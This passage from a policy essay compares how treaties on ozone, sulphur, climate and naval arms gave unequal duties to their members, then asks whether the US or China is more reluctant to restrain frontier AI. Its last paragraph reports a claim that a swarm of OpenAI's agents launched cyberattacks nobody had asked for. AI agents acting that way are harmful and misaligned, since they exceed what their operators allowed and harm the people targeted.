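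That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the grace period, because developed countries could have moved at the faster pace without developing countries. Compared with a treaty among only rich countries, the gain is whatever developing countries did because of the protocol. The delay alone did not persuade China and India, the two largest developing countries. The 1987 text already offered it, but they joined only after members had agreed in 1990 to help pay for substitutes through the Multilateral Fund.

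The Multilateral Fund started with $240 million for 1991–1993, and its budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million, including $429 million carried over from earlier years (Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026)). Donors have pledged a total of $5.14 billion, and the money has supported projects in 144 countries, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund credits these projects with phasing out about 510,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to ozone. This figure adds production to consumption, so it may count some chemicals twice.

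Article 5 states that developing countries' compliance with the cuts will depend on whether the funding and technology arrive. If a country can't meet its obligations because this support hasn't arrived, it can notify the secretariat, and the other members can't start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter. Each side therefore has a lawful response if the other falls short, as in a matching pledge, although one side contributes money and the other restraint.

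The arrangement has worked well over time, mainly because the differences were temporary and every CFC schedule ended at zero. Members used the same approach for HCFCs. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013 and cut it by 67.5 percent by 2025, and they have to end it in 2030, apart from a small allowance for purposes such as servicing old equipment. As a group they are ahead of schedule, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). But the agency is worried that they have produced more HCFCs than they consumed in every year since 2014. Deadlines don't guarantee compliance either. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

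The newer limits on HFCs also differ among developing countries. Most, including China, had to freeze their use in 2024, while India, Saudi Arabia and eight others have until 2028. The later group must eventually make a slightly larger cut, of 85 percent by 2047 compared with 80 percent by 2045 for the rest.

Developed countries could give other countries ten extra years to comply with CFC limits because those countries used few CFCs, and a country gained little power over others by using more. In a technology race, giving one side ten extra years to comply with limits would probably decide the winner.

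### Sulphur cuts based on what ecosystems can absorb

The 1994 Oslo sulphur protocol gave each country its own emissions ceiling, whereas the 1985 Helsinki Protocol had required a 30 percent cut from every member.

The ceilings were based partly on science. *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) aimed in the long term to bring sulphur deposits down to the *critical load*, the most an ecosystem can absorb without significant harm, as far as anyone knows. Some soils and lakes can absorb much less than others, so a tonne of sulphur does more damage if the wind carries it to a sensitive area. Modellers combined this information with each country's cost of cutting emissions to calculate the cheapest way to close at least 60 percent of the gap between 1990 deposits and the critical loads.

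The table shows some of the results, taken from the treaty as printed in Tractatenblad (1994), the official Dutch treaty series. Emissions are in thousands of tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year.

| Country | Emissions, 1980 | Emissions, 1990 | Ceiling for 2000 | Change, 1980 to 2000 (%) | Change by final deadline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7,494 | 5,803 | 1,300 | −83 | −87 (2005) |
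| Sweden | 507 | 130 | 100 | −80 | −80 (2000) |
| United Kingdom | 4,898 | 3,780 | 2,449 | −50 | −80 (2010) |
| Russia (European part) | 7,161 | 4,460 | 4,440 | −38 | −40 (2010) |
| Poland | 4,100 | 3,210 | 2,583 | −37 | −66 (2010) |
| Greece | 400 | 510 | 595 | +49 | +43 (2010) |

The treaty's percentages overstate Greece's effort. It lists cuts of 0, 3 and 4 percent but measures them from the ceiling for 2000, which was well above what Greece had emitted in either 1980 or 1990.

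Together, the national ceilings for 2000 were 51 percent below 1980 emissions. A uniform cut could hardly have come close, since Britain and Poland had refused in 1985 to commit to a 30 percent cut and Greece was planning an increase. Britain and Poland both signed in Oslo. The United States, which had a separate air quality agreement with Canada, did not take part.

Much of the cut in these figures had already happened, so the extra restraint was smaller than it appears. In the countries for which the treaty gives 1990 figures, emissions had fallen by 30 percent between 1980 and 1990, and the ceilings required a further 30 percent cut from the 1990 level. Russia's ceiling was less than half a percent below its 1990 emissions. A government can more easily offer what it expects to do anyway when each country has its own limit.

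The negotiators tried to guard against this by requiring any country whose ceiling was weaker than its share in the modellers' calculation to "make every effort" to accept a stricter one later. This obligation was weak, especially because any change to the ceilings needed consensus.

The approach has nevertheless lasted. Governments extended it to other pollutants in the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, and in December 2025 they were discussing how to revise that protocol (Pollution Online (2025)). The European Union's emissions of sulphur oxides fell by 95 percent between 1990 and 2023, according to European Environment Agency figures in HumanProgress' *European Union Reports Pollution Lower in 2023 Than in 2005*. In *Most EU Member States on track*, the European Environment Agency reports that 25 member states have already met their sulphur dioxide commitments for 2030. EU law and the shift from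 coal to gas account for a good deal of this progress, so it can't all be credited to the protocol.

Critical loads probably helped governments accept unequal ceilings, because a country could attribute a deep cut to geography and cost. No one has a comparable measure of how much risk from AI the world can absorb.

### Kyoto's two lists of countries

The Kyoto Protocol gave emission targets to industrialised countries and none to developing countries. The targets also varied among industrialised countries. For 2008–2012, they required average emissions to be 8 percent below 1990 levels in the European Union, 7 percent below in the United States and 6 percent below in Japan. Russia could emit as much as in 1990, although its emissions had since fallen by roughly a third, and Australia could emit 8 percent more. Castro (2016), in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities Beyond the Nation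 State*, calls the climate regime's two rigid groups the most extreme case of differentiation in environmental treaties.

Kyoto's targets together came to about 5 percent below 1990 emissions. Binding targets for every country would probably have been impossible, because China, India and most other developing countries refused to accept any. Kyoto therefore went further on paper than a uniform treaty could have, but the largest emitter with a target withdrew, and several formerly communist countries could meet their targets without making any effort to cut emissions.

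The US Senate had objected to the split in advance. In July 1997 it resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that set new limits for industrialised countries unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period. It also ruled out any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority. Castro (2013) suggests in *Regime design and cooperation* that countries that don't benefit from special treatment may be less likely to join a treaty that offers it to others, and gives the United States as an example.

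The Senate's resolution was a fairly loose matching condition. It required developing countries to start in the same period as the United States, which ruled out a grace period like Montreal's, but a scheduled limit on the growth of their emissions might have been enough, without any cut. The Senate had accepted such a delay in 1988, when it approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0. One likely reason for the difference is that the ozone exemption had a cap and an end date, whereas Kyoto's exemption had neither and covered the energy use of America's competitors.

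Kyoto's division of countries became outdated because governments had drawn up the list of industrialised countries in 1992, and no rule moved a country onto it as it grew richer. South Korea and Singapore, for example, never had targets. Castro contrasts this with the Montreal Protocol, which used consumption per person to decide which countries qualified for a delay, and suggests that automatic rules for moving countries between groups might prevent some of the damage. Countries without targets also had good reason to defend the list. By Kyoto's second round, which began in 2013, Japan and Russia were also refusing new targets.

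Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target for limiting emissions, which *Shifting Traction* calls "self-differentiation". The old division of countries into two lists survives mainly in finance, where one group has to provide money and another is entitled to receive it, as *Dynamic differentiation and common but differentiated responsibilities under the Paris Agreement* explains. Letting countries choose their own targets ended the argument over who belonged on which list, but it also removed any assurance that the targets together would limit emissions enough.

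### A fixed ratio between rival navies

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive new battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit their fleets. The parties were potential enemies limiting the weapons that made them powerful, so this case is closer to an AI race than the environmental treaties are.

The table gives the limits, in tons, for the three largest navies. The figures come from *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). Capital ships were the battleships and battlecruisers that formed the core of a fleet.

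| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Ceiling for capital ships as navies replaced them | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Ceiling for aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |

Both ceilings follow a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty also stopped nearly all construction of capital ships for ten years and required the three countries to scrap many ships they had already built or started.

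An equal ceiling would have restrained the three fleets less or failed. A limit of 525,000 tons each would have raised Japan's allowance by 210,000 tons and the combined total from 1,365,000 to 1,575,000. A limit of 315,000 tons each would have required the United States and Britain to give up 210,000 more tons apiece, and it is hard to imagine either agreeing.

The U.S. Naval Institute says Britain and Japan welcomed a pause in building warships but objected to the ratio. Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, not 60. Negotiators rarely know exactly what the least willing party will accept, but the US delegation knew Tokyo would settle for 60 if it had to, because American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams.

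In return, the United States promised Japan not to build new bases or fortifications on most of its Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam, and Britain made a similar promise about Hong Kong. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. These promises made Japan safer in its own waters than the tonnage figures suggest. Japan also kept a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted it to scrap. To preserve the ratio, the other governments let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones, so the concession to Japan, which had the smallest of the three fleets, allowed all three countries to have larger fleets.

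Some Japanese leaders thought 60 percent was a good bargain if the alternative was to fall further behind. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, saw that mutual limits would reduce the American fleet and make it less of a threat. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, believed that Japan could not win a building race against American industry. He saw the agreement as "a treaty to restrict the other parties", according to *Washington Naval Treaty*.

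The limits held for capital ships, but competition moved to cruisers. The treaty restricted the size and guns of cruisers but not their number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended unequal limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines (EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*). Japan won equality in submarines and more than 60 percent in some other classes, but nationalists and many naval officers still called the treaty a humiliation, and a gunman shot the prime minister who had accepted it.

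In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Under its terms, one country's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so it lapsed at the end of 1936, after just over 13 years in force.

### Castro's comparison of environmental regimes

In a 2013 study, Castro looks for wider patterns in the International Regimes Database, using the same coded cases as Breitmeier, Underdal and Young. Castro tests three expectations: that differentiation makes countries more likely to join a treaty, that it improves compliance, and that it makes the treaty worse at solving the problem. The third effect might occur because weaker duties achieve less, or because countries with privileges lobby to keep them.

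Castro measured participation by the share of relevant countries that joined and how long they took to ratify. The other two measures come from experts' judgements of whether a regime had improved compliance and whether it had helped to reduce the problem. The regressions control for factors such as how well people understood the problem, how far interests conflicted and how unequal the parties' power was.

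| Outcome | Separate categories of member | Different central duties | Different timing or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant countries that joined | 7 to 13 points higher, not significant | 15 points higher, not significant | 7 points higher, not significant |
| Average time to ratify | 2.4 to 4.4 years shorter, significant in three of six models | 6.6 years shorter, significant | 1.1 years shorter, not significant |
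| Chance that the regime improved compliance | 24 points higher, significant in four of six models | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chance that the regime reduced the problem | 26 points lower, significant in three of six models | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In this table, "significant" includes results that pass only the lenient 10 percent test, such as all three problem-solving results. The 24- and 26-point figures each come from one of the models.

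Castro concludes that the results confirm all three expectations, which seems too strong. The clearest results on compliance and problem-solving concern separate categories of member, and some of these categories have little to do with restraint, such as the Antarctic Treaty's division between members that take part in decisions and those that don't. Among the measures of unequal duties, the only clear result is faster ratification. Later deadlines, which seem to have worked well for the ozone layer, had no significant effect on any outcome.

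Compliance may also be better only because lighter duties are easier to meet. Negotiators may be more likely to create special categories when a problem is already hard to solve, in which case differentiation would be associated with poor results without causing them. Some of the findings on money are difficult to explain without this kind of selection. Regimes that paid for developing countries to attend negotiations attracted a 17.5-point larger share of the relevant countries but did much worse at reducing the problem. Castro finds this puzzling, since travel grants should not make pollution worse.

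Separate categories were more strongly linked with compliance where interests conflicted more and where decisions came closer to needing unanimity. This pattern would matter for rivals if it held up, but the compliance models had at most 88 observations, and Castro warns that the samples are small for this kind of regression.

### Fairness and rank

Unequal duties are usually fairer because countries differ in how much they contributed to a problem, what they can afford and how much a given cut would cost them. A common commitment is simpler to negotiate and did well in some laboratory experiments, but it doesn't account for these differences.

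Between rivals, unequal terms also affect who comes out ahead. Suppose the leader has 100 units of some capability and the follower has 60.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Argument for its fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 60 | Both stop at the same time |
| Equal cut of 20 percent | 80 | 48 | Both give up the same share |
| Equal ceiling of 80 | 80 | Up to 80 | Both have the same rights |
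| Leader freezes, follower gets a delay | 100 | 60, then possibly more than 100 | Latecomers need time to develop |

Each rule can be reasonably defended, and each also determines who may lead. The leader will tend to find the first two fair, and the follower the last two. Greece could accept a different sulphur ceiling from Germany's without changing the balance of power between them, but a limit on warships, or on computing power for AI, restricts what the rivals are competing over.

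A ratio can still suit the weaker side while it expects to lose an open race, as Katō and Yamamoto did. The ratio becomes harder to accept if that side grows more confident, or if its politicians come to see it as a statement of national inferiority. At the last round of naval talks, in London in 1935–36, Japan asked for a common upper limit for all the major navies. The United States and Britain refused, arguing that they had to defend more than one ocean, so equal fleets would leave Japan the strongest power in the western Pacific. The Japanese delegation walked out in January 1936.

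## Whether the United States or China is the more reluctant party on AI

A government can offer a laggard a later deadline, a smaller share or a payment only if it knows which country is the laggard and roughly how much restraint that country would accept. In 1921 the United States knew this about Japan because it was reading Japanese telegrams. On AI, outsiders have to infer it from what the American and Chinese governments say, sign, vote for and require of their own companies.

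This evidence does not directly show how much restraint each government would accept if its rival accepted the same, which is what matters for a matching pledge. A president who rejects limits may be thinking of limits that bind only Americans, and a government that praises global rules may expect someone else to block them. Still, the evidence is enough to rule out that either country is the more reluctant one on every issue.

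### Summits and UN votes

The two governments have had to take a position on the same text many times since 2023. The table lists ten of these occasions. All the texts were non-binding except the one in the last UN vote, which appointed the members of a scientific panel.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
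| November 2023 | Declaration on AI safety, Bletchley Park | Signed | Signed |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Abstained |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement on AI safety, Seoul | Signed | Did not sign |
| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, Paris | Refused | Signed |
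| November 2025 | UN committee vote on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | UN vote appointing a scientific panel on AI | Against | For |
| February 2026 | Declaration on AI, New Delhi | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Until the end of 2024, China was more likely to hold back. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States was usually the more reluctant party.

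The United States refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit, the case people most often cite as evidence that it is the more reluctant party. About 60 countries signed, including China, and Vice President JD Vance warned the meeting that too much regulation could kill the industry. But the statement put no limit on any AI system, so China gave up nothing by signing. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security, which shows that a government can reject a statement for being too weak as well as too strong.

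At the New Delhi summit a year later, both countries joined more than 80 others in endorsing a declaration. Because it was voluntary, the United States could endorse it even as Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

UN votes are also weak evidence of which country is more reluctant. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. The United States objected to the UN's role, and a government could share that objection while favouring strict bilateral limits. In 2024, the United States and China each sponsored a general resolution on AI, and each supported the other's.

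The autonomous weapons votes are slightly more informative because the resolutions dealt with a specific technology, and the United States went from voting for one to voting against. China abstained both times. It has said for years that it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper it defined the unacceptable ones so narrowly that banning them would cover hardly any real weapon. A weapon had to be lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expected.

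China's main official proposal is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it published in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai. The plan calls for risk assessments, tests, shared information about threats and a central role for the UN. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. The plan also calls for faster construction of computing infrastructure and wider use of AI. It sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how quickly companies may improve it.

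Three days earlier, the White House had published its own action plan, *Winning the Race*. It directed federal agencies to remove regulations that slow AI down and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. But it also directed a government testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The two plans overlap on this subject more than their titles suggest.

### What each country requires at home

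Domestic rules should be better evidence than signatures, because they burden companies. By this measure, China is the stricter country. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. China has also required AI-generated content to be labeled since September 2025.

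However, much of the Chinese assessment concerns what a chatbot might say, especially about politics. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public, so a company can train a very powerful model without being subject to them. A government can regulate heavily for political control and still have little interest in slowing its laboratories.

China shows signs of a broader concern. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, reports that Chinese authorities published as many national standards on AI safety in the first half of 2025 as in the previous three years, and that the country's leading laboratories have signed a voluntary safety pledge. Standards and pledges can be weak, but these at least cover some of the risks that worry American researchers.

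When Trump took office, he revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. According to the essay, his administration has avoided federal AI legislation and pressed the states to hold back as well. California nevertheless enacted a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. This law bears more directly on frontier AI restraint than most of China's rules do, although it doesn't require anyone to slow down and the White House opposes state laws of this kind.

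Looking only at statutes also leaves out much of what Washington can do to a company through contracts and export controls. For example, the Pentagon barred the use of Anthropic's model Claude after the company insisted on guarantees about military use, as China Focus recounts. One of the company's conditions concerned fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to let the company write that condition into a contract, arguing that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. The dispute therefore doesn't prove that the Pentagon wanted weapons without human control.

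### From September to December 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesperson announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

On the weekend of 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. Both governments responded on Monday the 14th. Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He also told an audience by telephone that the appeal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not stop American progress. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported these remarks and concluded that both leaders had rejected a slowdown.

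The evidence of reluctance is much better for Trump than for Xi Jinping. China's answer came from Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun. In the English version, carried by Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. Guo did not mention a slowdown. In the Chinese version, published in Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), a reporter had asked about American companies describing Chinese AI as a threat, and the words translated as "fear-mongering" are closer to "spreading threat narratives". So Guo was at least partly objecting to what Amodei had said about China. Guo also called on everyone to promote AI's development, which is hardly support for pacing. Beijing seems to have declined to back a slowdown without expressly refusing one.

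#### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the clearest account of what the two sides agreed on AI. They would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), listed almost the same two commitments.

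Even here the accounts differ in one respect. The White House reported that the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, whereas the Chinese list uses only "AI". This seemingly trivial difference shows that a point one government announces as agreed can be missing from the other's version.

The channel is the firmest result of the autumn, since both governments announced it in similar words, but it commits neither to any restraint. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A government can also agree to a hotline and not use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

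ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the working-level contacts. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then gave reporters a fuller version of the talks. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes him as describing an agreement to jointly prevent the misuse of AI. He also said the leaders had observed that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths and not guard against each other. It is hard to believe that Trump meant this as a promise to relax controls on chip sales to China, though Beijing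 would probably like people to hear it that way.

Over the next month, Chinese officials argued for something wider than a bilateral deal. When asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue was enough of a framework for governing AI, Guo welcomed it but said the UN should remain the main channel (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). On 23 October, Wang proposed that the two countries discuss rules and standards that could apply globally, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

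#### The Shenzhen summit

In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said what Washington expected from the next meeting: the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared weakening American leadership. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

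On 19 November in Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought at least minimum guardrails were a good idea but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. It also reports that he opposed strong regulation on the same day, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he spoke against global rules. An undefined minimum is compatible with both Xi's call for coordination and Trump's opposition to strong regulation and global rules.

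The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). It sounded like the most substantial agreement of the autumn, but Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention it, only Xi's general remark about human control. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

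Bessent's wording leaves the rule's scope unclear. He first applied it to "any military decisions", but then referred to "major military actions" and to launching a "major military operation". A missile-defence system that fires by itself would break the first version but might be allowed under the second. It is also unclear what counts as human involvement, since a person who approves a list of a thousand targets in an hour is, in some sense, involved in every strike.

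The table separates the autumn's announcements by who made them.

| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Agreed | Uses "AI" |
| Jointly preventing misuse | Shared risks mentioned in general terms | Agreed, according to Wang |
| Exchanging methods of testing before release | Expected, according to Bessent | Not in the September list or the November report |
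| Minimum guardrails | Agreed but undefined, according to Trump | Not in the November report |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | General call for human control |

The omission of something from a Chinese report doesn't prove that Xi refused it. Beijing may have preferred to leave out a military matter, or Bessent may have presented a friendly exchange as an agreement. Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons is narrower but better established, because both governments announced it.

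By 5 December, the two governments had announced nothing further on AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs were the main unresolved issue.

### Losing a lead and locking one in

American officials mostly cite China to explain their reluctance. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which Bessent said were being used in cyberattacks. On this view, safety depends on who is ahead, so a restraint that ended the American lead would make the country less safe even if it made each model safer.

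Chinese critics view the American lead from the position of the country trying to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi was unhappy with American efforts to contain China's progress and saw AI as a rare chance to change the technological balance of power. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, dismissed Amodei's letter as an attempt to hold on to a vanishing lead.

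The fullest version of this argument appeared in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published by Global Times, a state-run newspaper that often takes a harder line than Chinese diplomats do. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that compulsory tests and audits would slow later entrants more than the leaders, who could easily afford them.

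The article presents this as the finding of an investigation into the companies' true motives. It is fairly good evidence of what Beijing is content for people to hear, but not of anyone's motives, since the analysts had no inside knowledge and companies can sincerely fear a technology they also profit from. Some of this suspicion exists in Washington too. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning an industry's use of regulation for its own benefit.

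One of the paper's complaints is easy to verify. Amodei wanted China to accept limits on the pace of development while the United States kept withholding advanced chips, and Forlini reports the same combination. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would get in return besides American restraint.

The American and Chinese objections are compatible because they concern different slowdowns. The United States fears that it would lose its lead if it slowed down alone, while China fears that a joint slowdown would preserve that lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American models score 100 on a capability scale and Chinese models 80, and that both improve by 10 points a year. If only the Americans slow to 5 points a year, China catches up in four years. If both slow to 5, the gap stays at 20 points, and China needs four years instead of two to reach today's American level.

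American fears therefore make most sense if China doesn't match the slowdown or secretly breaks its promise, while Chinese fears make most sense if both sides comply. So which country is the laggard may depend on the proposal. The United States looks more reluctant when politicians argue about slowing down in general, but China might well be more reluctant if offered an equal speed limit that both could verify. Neither government has had to answer such an offer in public.

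### Comparing the two issue by issue

Underdal applied the law to each measure separately, which makes a considerable difference for AI. The table's last column is a judgement based on the public record, not a measurement of any party's limit.

| Issue | United States | China | More reluctant party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed in 2024 | Neither |
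| Human control of other weapons | Reports an agreement; voted against the 2025 resolution | Supports human control in general; abstained in 2025 | Unclear |
| Incident alerts | Agreed | Agreed | Neither |
| Testing before release | No general federal law; expects to exchange methods | Compulsory assessment of many public services | United States on compulsion, unclear on dangerous capabilities |
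| Binding international rules | Opposes global governance | Favours global rules made through the UN | United States |
| Limits on pace | Trump rejects them | No support and no express refusal | Unclear |
| A pause | No offer | No offer | Neither is willing, on present evidence |

*Testing* is probably the issue where the two countries' experts could find the most to discuss. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries had yet to agree on basics such as the role of government, which models to test and how to test them. Both countries also want to keep dangerous abilities away from others. Chen expected the leaders to discuss how to stop non-state groups from using AI to attack financial systems or critical infrastructure. Tests for that kind of misuse needn't change who is ahead if they are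 quick and neither side has to hand over its models.

The United States is clearly the more reluctant party on binding rules, but China has had to commit to very little in supporting them. As long as Washington refuses, Beijing never has to say which binding limit it would accept on its own laboratories. Its statements support rules, standards and UN leadership without specifying a numerical limit, an inspector or a penalty. If an American president agreed to negotiate a treaty with all three, China might turn out to be the more reluctant party.

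The table doesn't make clear which country is more reluctant to limit the *pace* of AI development, because Trump has explicitly refused and China has mostly been silent. Chen said that China would not need American permission to speed up or slow down, and that Xi would follow his own agenda. This suggests that Beijing could slow down for its own reasons, such as a serious accident or fear of unemployment, but would resist appearing to do so at Washington's request. How the offer is made might matter to China almost as much as the amount of restraint.

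A pause is stricter than a limit on pace, so a government that rejects any such limit presumably rejects a pause as well. The one plausible exception is a short halt after a serious incident, when both governments would fear the same thing and the new channel might help.

### Elections and the capability gap

The table of signatures and votes shows how much the American position can change with an election. Under Biden, the United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons and signed a safety statement in Seoul that China wouldn't sign. Under Trump, it opposed a similar resolution and refused to sign a statement in Paris that China had signed. Another president could reverse these positions in January 2029, and a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, so one president's pledge doesn't settle what the country will accept.

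China's position has also changed, without an election. It endorsed the first declaration on military AI but not the next two. Beijing has never fully explained why, but one possible reason is that American allies hosted all three meetings and drafted the texts while relations were getting worse.

Beliefs about the capability gap may matter more than elections. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet only while its leaders expected to lose an open race. By the same reasoning, Chinese leaders might prefer a matched limit to an unlimited race if they privately agree with Bessent that Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If they agree with Babic that the gap between models is shrinking, they have good reason to keep racing. Both claims could be true, because a company can build impressive models on inferior chips, and this makes it hard to guess how large Chinese leaders think the gap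 is.

A narrower gap could also make the United States either more or less reluctant, because it would make an American slowdown more dangerous if China didn't reciprocate but would make Chinese participation more valuable. A government with a comfortable lead has room to slow down but may see no need for a deal. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that competition had nothing to do with the understanding on military decisions. That may be true of a rule that humans must approve an attack, which leaves both countries free to build better systems, but it would be much harder to say about a limit on capability.

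### Whether any third country matters

A third state would be pivotal if a deal between Washington and Beijing couldn't work without it, and no state currently seems pivotal for limits on frontier models. China Focus estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries own the chips, computing power and models at the frontier. If Britain, France or the United Arab Emirates refused to join a slowdown, they would still take a long time to catch up.

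That could change if a slowdown lasted. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models, and Global Times cites a report that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Companies in other countries could keep improving these models while the original developers held back. Computing power is also available abroad. The chip rules that the Commerce Department tightened in November cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, and a country with enough of these data centres could help either side get around a limit.

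Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have a different kind of influence, because the most advanced chips depend on Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Dutch machines. They could help enforce a limit on computing power or weaken it, but all three depend heavily on the United States for security and would find it hard to act alone.

Military AI is the clearest case in which a third country could be the most reluctant party. Russia, which was not present in Shenzhen, has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and voted against the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in both 2023 and 2025. The United States and China can promise each other that a human will decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, since each has its own reasons to avoid an accidental war. But American generals plan for Russian forces as well as Chinese ones, and they would be reluctant to give up a faster weapon that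 Russia was free to use.

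## What matching would yield for frontier AI

The best-known plan for slowing AI down, from Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), has three steps, and only one of them needs China's agreement. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down: AI now helps to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), which has made progress much faster since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

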